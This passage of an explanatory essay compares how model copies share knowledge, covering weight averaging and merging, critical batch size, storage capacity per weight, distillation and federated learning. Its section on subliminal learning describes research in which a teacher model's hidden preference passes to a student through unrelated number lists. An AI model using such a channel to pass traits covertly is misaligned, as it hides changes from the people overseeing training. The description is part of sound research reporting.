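Model merging often uses the same division, with each of k experts contributing 1/k of its weight change. If an expert's full change would remove all the error it was trained to remove, and that error grows with the square of the distance from the expert's final weights, then applying 1/k of the change leaves (1 − 1/k)² of the error. This is 64 per cent with five experts and 79 per cent with nine.

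Merging should therefore get worse as the number of experts grows, but Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained experts in nine fields of mathematics, science and coding, and built 10,866 merged models from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. On average, the error over all nine fields fell as they added experts, roughly according to

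error = floor + A / k

where A is a constant for each size of model. By this formula, merging five experts achieves 80 per cent of the improvement over a single expert that any number of experts could bring, and merging nine achieves 89 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' theory for this is consistent with dilution. As k grows, the differences between the experts cancel and the merged change approaches the mean change, which determines the floor. A larger k improves the estimate of what the experts have in common. These experts probably had a lot in common, because they all learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Much less might remain after merging experts in unrelated subjects.

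### When more copies stop helping

Dilution matters little when the copies read similar text, because they compute similar changes. But the more similar their changes are, the less each additional copy contributes.

The true gradient, G, is the average gradient over all the text a model might train on. A batch gives only an estimate of it, and averaging over more examples makes the estimate less noisy. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which predicts when a larger batch stops being worthwhile. Its simplest form is

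B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The numerator is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights. The denominator is the sum of the true gradient's squared entries. Suppose a model has a single weight, its true gradient is 0.1, and the gradients of individual examples vary around that value with a standard deviation of 10. The noise scale is 10² / 0.1² = 10,000. In a batch of 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the mean gradient is 10 / √10,000 = 0.1, as large as the true gradient.

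With the best learning rate for each batch size B, one step reduces the error by

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

When the batch size B is far below the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the improvement from each step. Doubling does almost nothing when B is far above the noise scale, because two batches then give almost the same gradient. Even a perfect gradient gives only the best direction from the current weights, so training needs a new gradient after each step.

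Over a whole training run, this leads to a relation between the number of steps, S, and the number of tokens processed, E:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach a given level of performance, however large the batch, and E_min is the smallest number of tokens, however many steps it takes. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min, and the theory predicts that it is about equal to the noise scale. Since E = B × S, the relation becomes

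S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

The table applies these formulas to a critical batch size of 4 million tokens, with each copy reading 16,000 tokens per step.

| Copies | Tokens per batch | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 4 million | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 16 million | 1.25 | 5 |
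| 2,500 | 40 million | 1.1 | 11 |
| 25,000 | 400 million | 1.01 | 101 |

Going from 25 copies to 250 cuts the number of steps by more than four-fifths. Increasing the number of copies further to 2,500 cuts the steps only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, and the copies must process 5.5 times as much text to reach the same performance. Each copy still sends an update of the same nominal size.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks including image recognition, language and video games. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for the game Dota 2. It also grew during training, and their theory implies it should be larger for more complex tasks. Hinton's copies, with their varied experiences, might therefore be useful in larger numbers than copies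 that all read much the same thing.

### Recent measurements of the critical batch size

The noise scale is a poor guide to the critical batch size for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took saved versions of the models from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the error. The noise scale underestimated that batch size by several orders of magnitude.

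The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size rose. This run needed 43 per cent fewer steps than the original and finished with a slightly lower error.

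Other researchers have related the critical batch size to D, the total number of tokens in a training run. *Power Lines* (2025) trained models with many combinations of batch size and amount of data, worked out how much data each batch size would need to reach the same error, and found that the critical batch size grows as a power of D. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from Zhang and colleagues, 22.91 × D^0.47, which gives a critical batch size of 4 million tokens for a run of about 150 billion and 10 million for a trillion.

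For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the same formula gives a batch size limit of 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens on a run of that length. The lowest error it reached varied by only 0.001 for batches up to 1 million tokens and by 0.004 at 2 million. The limit is therefore gradual, and its exact value depends on how much extra error a researcher will accept.

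Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that the relation between steps and tokens also has a flaw. It implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the fewest tokens, but in practice very small batches do worse with the usual optimiser. Schaipp instead models the final error with separate terms for batch size and number of steps. For a fixed amount of text, D tokens long, this makes the best batch 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, or about 4 million for a trillion-token run. With ten times as much text, the best batch is 3.7 times larger.

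For Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, the two formulas give batches of about 36 million and 19 million tokens, while its actual batches had 67 million. The formulas may be inaccurate for such a long run, since the experiments behind them used far shorter ones, or Kimi K2's developers may have accepted some waste to finish sooner.

Neither formula includes the number of weights, so a larger model raises Hinton's ratio but hardly changes how many copies can usefully contribute to an update.

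### Ordinary training already meets the conditions

Drift, dilution and saturation weaken Hinton's argument less than they might, because engineers avoid or limit all three whenever they train a large model. In the standard arrangement, called data parallelism, the copies synchronise after every batch, so they never drift apart. Each batch usually mixes many kinds of text, so the copies' gradients have a lot in common, and engineers can choose a batch size near the critical one.

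Training of this kind shows that averaging works at the scale Hinton describes, though the thousand copies are then really one learner. As long as the batch stays well below the critical size, they can finish in close to a thousandth of the time one copy would take, apart from communication delays, a speedup that a thousand people couldn't get by dividing up a degree.

In Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton describes something more ambitious, with thousands of models "getting experience from thousands of different places". Agents that worked separately for months and then averaged their weights would be closer to the merging experiments than to ordinary training. To stop their weights drifting apart, they would have to synchronise as they learned, perhaps every hundred steps, as in DiLoCo.

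## How many examples it takes to pass on a whole model's knowledge

Models can still share knowledge by distillation when they have drifted too far apart to average or never had the same layout. Passing on everything a trillion-weight model can store takes at least 120 billion tokens if the teacher gives only hard targets, and would probably take trillions in practice. A student that starts close to its teacher may need far fewer.

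### A teacher with three weights

The simplest teacher multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose d is 3 and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5. A student that knows this structure but not the weights can find them from three of the teacher's answers.

| Input | Teacher's answer | What the student can work out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | The first weight is 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | The second weight is 1 − 2 = −1 |
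| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | The third weight is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

The student now has an exact copy of the teacher. Sending the weights directly would also have taken three numbers, so distillation is as efficient as copying here. The inputs have to be independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If the third input had been (2, 1, 0), the sum of the first two, the student could have predicted the answer and would have learned nothing about the third weight.

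Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a similar result for a student that learns by gradient descent. Their teacher uses the weighted sum to compute the probability that an input belongs to the first of two classes. The student starts with all its weights at zero and trains until it matches those probabilities. It ends up with exactly the teacher's weights if it trains on d or more random inputs, but with fewer it learns only the part of the weights that can be determined from the inputs. If it trained on only the first two inputs in the table, for example, it would have the weights (2, −1, 0), with the third still at its starting value.

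A teacher can use fewer answers if each has more digits. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9, such as 4, 7 and 2, the single input (100, 10, 1) gives the answer 472, whose digits are the three weights.

### A teacher that only answers yes or no

Suppose the same teacher outputs only whether its weighted sum is positive. The student can never learn the overall scale of the weights, because (2, −1, 0.5) and (4, −2, 1) give the same output for every input. It can learn the weights' proportions, but only approximately.

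Each answer places the teacher's weights on one side of a plane. The first few answers rule out large parts of the space of possible weights. As *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) explains, the remaining region then becomes so small that most new planes don't cross it, so the student could have predicted the corresponding answers.

Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, worked out how little such answers can carry. If the inputs are fixed in advance, M answers about K weights contain at most

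K × log2(2eM / K) bits

where e is about 2.718. For three weights, 1,000 answers contain at most 32 bits and a million answers at most 62, whereas three 16-bit weights take up 48. A student that chooses each question in the light of earlier answers can do much better, because it can keep halving the remaining possibilities and gain up to one bit each time.

*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives the lowest error that any student can expect when the teacher has many weights and the inputs are random. Once the student has many yes-or-no answers per weight, this error is about 0.442 divided by the number of answers per weight. Reaching an error rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 44 answers per weight, or about 44,000 for a teacher with 1,000 weights. With 1,000 exact numbers instead, the student could match that teacher perfectly.

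These formulas don't apply to a language model, whose weights act through many layers and whose hard targets have up to 128,000 possible values. It is easier to start from how much information the model's weights hold.

### How many bits a weight can store

A weight that takes up 16 bits in a file stores much less than that, between 2 and 4 bits in most experiments.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people to measure how much knowledge a language model stores. They randomly generated each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote these up as a short biography. Given the number of options for each attribute, a biography of about 50 words contains roughly 48 bits of information about the person. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million people, then used each model's errors to calculate the minimum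 number of bits it must have stored.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

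*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no patterns to help a model predict it. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger collections of these sequences. The models memorised small collections completely, but the total amount they memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 increased average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

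The result depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2 bits per weight for a small add-on to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be too low because the largest dataset gave the highest figure. All of these are lower limits in the sense that a better training method might store more in the same weights. The largest models in the random-sequence tests had only 20 million weights, so applying the results to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation.

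### The minimum number of tokens

At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion weights hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. The number of tokens needed to transfer them depends on how much the student learns from each one.

| Bits learned per token | Tokens for 2 trillion bits | Tokens for 3.6 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 17, the ceiling for a hard target | 120 billion | 210 billion |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
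| 1 | 2 trillion | 3.6 trillion |

Developers train models on much more text than this minimum. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens were at least 70 times the minimum at 17 bits per token and about four times the minimum at 1 bit. Smaller models exceed the minimum by much more. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 29 billion bits, which 1.7 billion tokens could supply at 17 bits each. Its training text was about 9,000 times as long.

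Soft targets would reduce the minimum number of tokens. If a student learned all 288 bits in each shortened soft target from Samsung's experiments, it would need 7 to 12.5 billion tokens.

These figures assume that the teacher stores as much as its weights can hold. A teacher that stores less has less to pass on, and not everything it stores is worth passing on. Morris and colleagues found that when a model is trained on more text than it can memorise, it starts to learn general patterns instead of individual passages. A general pattern can take very few bits to store, as with the rule for adding two numbers, which can be used to answer an unlimited number of questions.

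The figures also assume that every token gives the student new information and that the student retains all of it, which is far from true in practice.

### How often a student has to see a fact

The models that stored 2 bits per weight had seen each fact about 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording. Models that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight.

Repeating each fact greatly increases the amount of text needed. If a biography takes 70 tokens and contains 48 bits, 2 trillion bits would fill about 42 billion biographies, or 2.9 trillion tokens. Showing each one 1,000 times would take 2.9 quadrillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many as Kimi K2 trained on. Storing only 1 bit per weight, with 100 exposures to each biography, would take about 150 trillion tokens, more than nine times Kimi K2's total. A teacher could use denser text than these biographies, but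 the student would probably still need many exposures to most facts.

Irrelevant training text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. When every useful passage started with the same special token, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, the reduction at 100 exposures was a factor of 2 instead of 20.

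In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to ordinary training text. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by about the same amount each time the number of exposures doubled.

Their main experiment also shows that a model can know a fact in one language and not in another. In a model with 360 million weights trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9 per cent as much as reading it in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9 per cent. A student model taught only in English might therefore be unable to answer questions in Arabic about much of what it had learned.

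Models need repetition partly because they forget. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned facts through many tiny changes to its weights, each of which faded unless the fact appeared again in training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that when the open model OLMo 2 was trained on a document once, most of the trace it left disappeared as training continued on other text.

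Tests that use invented facts are a hard case for this kind of learning, because nothing else in the training text helps the model guess those facts. Common facts are also less of a problem than rare ones, because they are repeated more often. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the capital of the United States might be mentioned a million times in one pass through a large collection of web pages.

### What large distillation experiments found

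The number of tokens also depends on what the student is for. Developers usually want a smaller model that performs well, and don't need it to know everything the teacher knows. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports many experiments to find out when distillation is the best way to get such a model.

The team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers on English web text, varying their size from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and the amount of text from a few billion to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' soft targets. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss using only the student's size, the number of tokens used for distillation and the teacher's own loss. So a large teacher trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot have the same effect if their losses are equal.

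Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training when the student's budget of tokens or computation stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had another use. Training a teacher just to produce one student took more computation than it saved. With enough text and computation, distillation could not reach a lower loss than ordinary training.

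A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, the divergence between its probabilities and the student's always grew. At first the student improved too, because it was imitating a better model, but past some point the teacher became so hard to imitate that the student got worse.

Storage limits explain part of this gap. At 3.6 bits per weight, a student with 198 million weights can hold 0.7 billion bits, while a teacher with 7.75 billion weights can hold 28 billion. The student therefore couldn't store everything the teacher knows, no matter how many examples it saw. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap also depends on how well training can find the right weights for the student.

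Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, which is good for a developer but means those students weren't copies.

### When the student starts close to the teacher

The number of examples a student needs also depends on its starting weights. In the three-weight example, a student that begins with (2, −1, 0) needs only one answer from the teacher, for the input (0, 0, 1), to match it. A student that begins with (2, −1, 0.5) already matches the teacher, so the same answer gives it no new information.

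Fine-tuning often needs little new information for the same reason, as with the 26-byte update that improved Qwen's mathematics. Gaber and colleagues also showed the effect of starting points by training a model on ordinary English and a second copy in which every word had a different token. Facts learned in one copy were of no use in the other. When matching tokens instead began training with identical weights, a fact in one copy was worth 78.6 per cent as much as a fact in the other.

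Subliminal learning is a more surprising example. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student could pick up a teacher's traits from text that appears to have nothing to do with them. Based on the descriptions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a typical experiment has four steps:

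1. Researchers instruct a language model to love a particular animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask the fine-tuned copy about its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

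### Why unrelated answers can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. Suppose both start at w, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let g be the gradient of the student's output, with one entry per weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately g · Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

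η × (g · Δ) × g

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ in the same way:

Δ · [η (g · Δ) g] = η (g · Δ)²

Because a square can't be negative, the step on any input either moves the student partly in the direction the teacher moved or has no effect along that direction. If Δ came from one training step on some task, the student's step should also reduce its error on that task, or at worst leave it unchanged.

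Suppose a model has three weights, and the teacher's training changed them by (0.5, −0.5, 0). The student trains on the teacher's answer to the input (1, 0, 1), where their outputs differ by 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the student's weights change by (0.1, 0, 0.1). This is a fifth of the teacher's change to the first weight, none of the change to the second, and an unwanted change to the third. Training on the teacher's answers to other inputs would correct these errors.

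Each numerical output gives the student one equation for Δ, as it did for the weights of the simple teacher. With enough independent equations, the student could recover all of Δ. A full soft target for the trillion-weight model supplies about 10,000 independent numbers, so a trillion equations would take at least 100 million tokens. This is only a theoretical minimum, and it assumes a very small Δ and extremely precise outputs.

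The proof fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. The same output may then depend on different connections in each network, as it did in the two networks that computed absolute values with their units in opposite roles. The difference between the teacher's and student's outputs would also reflect both their different starting points and what the teacher learned.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave the network some extra outputs that had no role in the task, and trained the teacher only to recognise digits. They then trained the student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label during this training, but it recognised digits much better than chance. The extra outputs changed when the teacher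 learned because they depended on the same earlier layers as the digit outputs. Noise worked better than real images, probably because it activates more of the network.

### How much a shared start matters

More recent experiments with language models suggest that a shared start helps this kind of learning a great deal but isn't essential, although Li and colleagues had called it "a strict prerequisite". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models with 160 million weights whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training text. The students trained on lists of numbers generated by teachers that preferred certain animals. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every comparison student did. The comparison students had trained on numbers from a model without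 the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Much of the signal in these small models came from how often each number appeared. The researchers generated new lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's lists, but in random order. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. In four larger models from another family, such lists produced only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect, so those students must have relied more on the context in which the numbers appeared.

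Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with models of 4 and 7 billion weights, it appeared only when they trained a small add-on, not when they trained all the weights. It also usually vanished if the student's general instructions during testing differed from those during training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model with a suitable learning rate. The disagreement may come from the different models and settings, but it suggests that a teacher's traits won't always pass to a student this way.

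Subliminal learning also transfers very little information. Choosing one animal from a hundred takes about 7 bits, and the teacher could have named its favourite in one word. When Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's soft targets instead of lists of numbers, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. That is efficient for a preference, but we can't infer much from it about how many texts it would take to transfer a trillion bits of facts.

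Distillation is closer to averaging when the teacher and student are copies with a shared start. Training on the teacher's answer then pushes the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, much like a small part of a weight update. If the models are unrelated, the student learns mostly from the content of the answer.

### Learning a rule from one sentence

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has objected that people can apply a rule after hearing it once, while models have needed many examples. If he is right, counting the bits exchanged underestimates human teaching, because a person can do more with each bit.

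Language models can now do the same, as long as the rule is in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." They then asked questions that required a model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, gave answers consistent with the fact 91 per cent of the time after reading it once in the prompt, and 4 per cent of the time without it.

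Huszár's objection is still strong for learning that changes the weights. O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on each fact in two ways. After repeatedly seeing the same statement in two formats, the model could often recite the fact but not use it. It scored 26 to 28 points higher when the researchers accepted any answer that stated the fact than when they required the correct conclusion. When it trained instead on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the difference fell to 3 or 4 points.

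The model also forgot earlier facts as it learned new ones. After learning 20 facts in succession, it answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 correctly if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it had trained on varied examples. Retention depended mainly on how the model learned the later facts. In a separate test, switching ten later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 38 percentage points, while changing the examples for the earlier fact made no clear difference.

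Two forms of distillation both preserved earlier facts less well than training directly on varied examples. The teacher had each fact in its prompt, and the student was trained to match the teacher's answers without seeing the fact. After 20 facts, a student trained on answers written by the teacher got 13 per cent of questions about earlier facts right. A student trained on its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities as targets, got 27 to 31 per cent right.

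Some of what the model seemed to forget was still in its weights. When the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it, the statement of the fact typically kept 69 per cent of the rise in log-probability it had gained from training. The failures may therefore come partly from difficulty using stored knowledge.

A model can pass on a rule in its prompt by writing it as a sentence, and any model that reads the same language can use the rule at once, whatever its weights. But the receiving model loses the rule once the sentence leaves its prompt. To keep it permanently, the model has to learn it in its weights, which still takes many examples.

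## Experiments that tried both methods on the same task

Several teams have tested sharing predictions and averaging weights on the same task, and the results are hard to predict from the number of bits exchanged. In one close comparison, sharing predictions worked as well as averaging while using a thousandth of the bits. In another, it worked much worse. When the networks had diverged, sharing predictions often worked better.

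### Two groups of machines that teach each other

In ordinary distillation, a finished teacher trains a student. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, describe a version in which several copies of a model teach one another while they are all still learning. The team worked at Google and included Hinton, and they called the method codistillation. Each copy tries to reduce the sum of two errors:

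error on its own data + mismatch with the average prediction of the other copies

The copies add the second term only after some training, because their first predictions are of little use to anyone.

The researchers wanted a way to use extra machines once adding them to gradient averaging no longer helped. They trained a language model on web text, using GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) and averaging their gradients at every step. Adding GPUs reduced the number of steps needed up to 128 GPUs, but training with 256 took as many steps as with 128. This is the kind of limit that the critical batch size describes.

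They then split 256 GPUs into two groups of 128. The GPUs in each group still averaged their gradients, while the two groups learned from each other by codistillation. The groups matched the best error of the 128-GPU baseline in half as many steps, then reached a lower one. Because they used twice as many GPUs for half as many steps, they had by then processed the same total amount of text as the baseline. Averaging gradients over all 256 GPUs would have taken twice as much text to match the baseline's best error.

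To test whether the gain came from shared knowledge, the researchers also ran codistillation with both groups training on the same text. This did only slightly better than the baseline, so most of the gain came from what each group had learned from text the other had not trained on.

Codistillation also helped on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It reached 75 per cent accuracy in 5,250 steps, compared with 7,250 for the baseline. The gain is smaller than it looks because codistillation used two groups. If each used the baseline's batch size, together they processed about 45 per cent more images than the baseline did.

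### What the groups sent

Every 50 steps, each of the two groups saved its complete weights to shared storage. The other group loaded them and ran this slightly old copy on its own text to compute the predictions, so the groups never sent each other any predictions. Anil and colleagues mention a server that would pass on predictions instead, but they did not build one.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of using another machine's weights, rather than a small message with a large one. Both arrangements sent weights. One GPU averages another's gradient into its own, whereas a codistilling group runs the other group's model to get its predictions.

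Sending the predictions would have required far more data than sending the weights. In 50 steps, each group read about 26 million tokens. The vocabulary had 24,006 tokens, so full soft targets at 16 bits per probability would have taken up 1.3 terabytes. The model's layer sizes suggest it had roughly 45 million weights, which would take up 90 megabytes in the same format. The predictions would therefore have been about 14,000 times larger than the weights, from which the receiving group could compute them. In general, full soft targets are larger than the weights when the number of tokens times the vocabulary size exceeds the number of weights.

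Anil and colleagues point out that averaging the two groups' weights would have made little sense, because separately trained networks may not match unit for unit. Outputs, however, mean the same thing in every network. Predictions also go out of date more slowly than gradients. Weights that were 50 steps old worked well, but exchanging weights only every 100 or 250 steps made learning slightly worse.

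### Averaging and predictions on the same 16 GPUs

Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020) ran the closest thing to a like-for-like test in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 16 GPUs in two ways. In the first, all 16 GPUs trained one model and averaged their gradients. In the second, called codistillation, two groups of eight GPUs each trained their own model, averaging gradients within the group and exchanging predictions between the two models. Both methods took the same number of steps and reached about 76.1 per cent accuracy, but codistillation sent about 1,000 times fewer bits between the two servers.

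ResNet-50's weights take up 800 million bits, and in a standard averaging scheme each GPU sends about twice that at every step. The predictions for one image cover 1,000 possible labels, so at 32 bits per label they take up 32,000 bits. Sending predictions for the 32 images on each GPU therefore takes about a million bits, compared with 1.6 billion for averaging.

To get this saving, the two models had to work through the same images together, because a model can compare its prediction with another model's only if both have processed the same image. With averaging, each copy can train on different data. The difference hardly mattered on ImageNet, where training passes over the same images many times, but it would matter for copies meant to cover as much new text as possible.

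Codistillation also failed to scale. On ImageNet, four models did no better than two, and they were much less accurate when they trained for half as many steps. Sodhani and colleagues concluded that replacing averaging among 16 GPUs with codistillation among 16 models is "not likely to work in practice". Hinton's argument is about thousands of copies, and averaging has a clear advantage in scaling that is unrelated to the size of the message.

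### Devices that cannot pool their data

Federated learning provides many more comparisons, because phones and hospitals often have slow connections as well as private data. In federated averaging, each device trains the shared model on its own data for a while and sends its weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Devices using federated distillation send predictions instead of weights.

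Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, tried an extreme form of federated distillation on handwritten digits. Each device had about 1,400 images, but only five of each of three digits. For each digit, the device averaged its model's outputs over all its images of that digit, and it sent only the resulting ten lists of ten numbers. Over 16 exchanges, a device sent and received 102,400 bits. Federated averaging required 1.23 billion, 12,000 times as many.

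With ten devices, federated averaging reached 91 per cent accuracy and distillation 75 per cent. With two devices, the figures were 81 and 72 per cent, so averaging also gained more from extra devices. Distillation probably did worse because it averaged the outputs for all 2s, which hid the fact that one particular 2 looks like a 3, the kind of detail that made soft targets so useful in the 2015 experiments. When the devices also downloaded a program that generated the digits they lacked, distillation rose to 86 per cent and averaging to 93. The download brought distillation's total to 48 million bits, still 26 times less than averaging needed.

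Most later methods keep the detail by having every device make predictions for the same inputs, usually a public dataset without labels. The message size then depends on the number of shared inputs and possible labels, so predictions are not always smaller than weights. *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search* (Medjadji, Kubler and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.2 megabytes of predictions per round for a task with 100 image labels. The weights of one common network took 75.3 megabytes, but those of a smaller one took only 14.2. Federated averaging was more accurate than distillation when the devices held similar data, but less accurate when they did not.

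Text classification can give larger savings because there are few possible labels. On questions from Yahoo Answers, *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2 megabytes of communication per device for predictions and 172 for SCAFFOLD, a form of federated averaging that corrects for drift, but distillation needed more rounds. The shared dataset also has to reach every device. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning for Communication-Efficient Collaborative Training with Non-IID Private Data* (2020) includes that transfer and still finds comparable accuracy for less total communication on two image tasks and two text tasks.

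Averaging predictions can partly remedy dilution, because each device's share of the average can vary with the input. If only one device in twenty has ever seen a cat, a plain average counts the other nineteen equally on cats. Kovalchuk and colleagues instead give each device more influence on inputs that resemble its own data, which helped most when the devices' data differed greatly. An ordinary average of model weights is the same for every input, so it can't favour one device on cats and another on lorries.

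### The same message used in two ways

In the most telling of these experiments, from *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020), the devices send their weights to the server exactly as in federated averaging, so the message is the same for both methods. The server averages the weights, then uses unlabelled images to train the averaged model to match the mean output of all the models it received.

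Twenty devices trained models to recognise ten kinds of object, with eight devices taking part in each round. Each of the eight made 40 passes over its own images before sending its weights. When the devices' data differed moderately, federated averaging took 104 rounds to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and adding distillation reduced this to 20. When the data differed strongly, federated averaging took 325 rounds to reach a lower target of 75 per cent, and adding distillation reduced this to 39.

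The extra step added no bits to any round, yet it cut the number of rounds by a factor of five to eight, so the weights evidently contained knowledge that averaging had lost. The server needed extra computation and a supply of images, neither of which plain averaging requires. Real images from other collections and artificial images both worked, but accuracy fell sharply with random noise. Forty passes also gave the copies a long time to drift apart, which makes averaging less effective.

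*Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of federated distillation published from 2020 to 2025, and all 51 report gains over averaging. The results of Jeong and Medjadji and their colleagues make it hard to believe that distillation never loses. Researchers who propose a new method have good reason to test it where averaging is weak, and the reported gains were largest when the devices' data differed most. Only about 11 of the 51 studies released their code. Three-quarters claimed to save communication, but only nine measured it in bytes.

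### Combining specialist language models

Full soft targets from a language model take many bits to send, so the devices in *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) send scores for only the most likely tokens, and send more or fewer scores depending on the quality of the connection. Sending weights can also take few bits if the devices train only a small add-on, although *FLoKD* (2026) points out that the number of bits needed to send add-ons grows with the size of the model. An add-on of 3 million weights at 16 bits each takes up 48 million bits, about the same as full soft targets for 23 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000.

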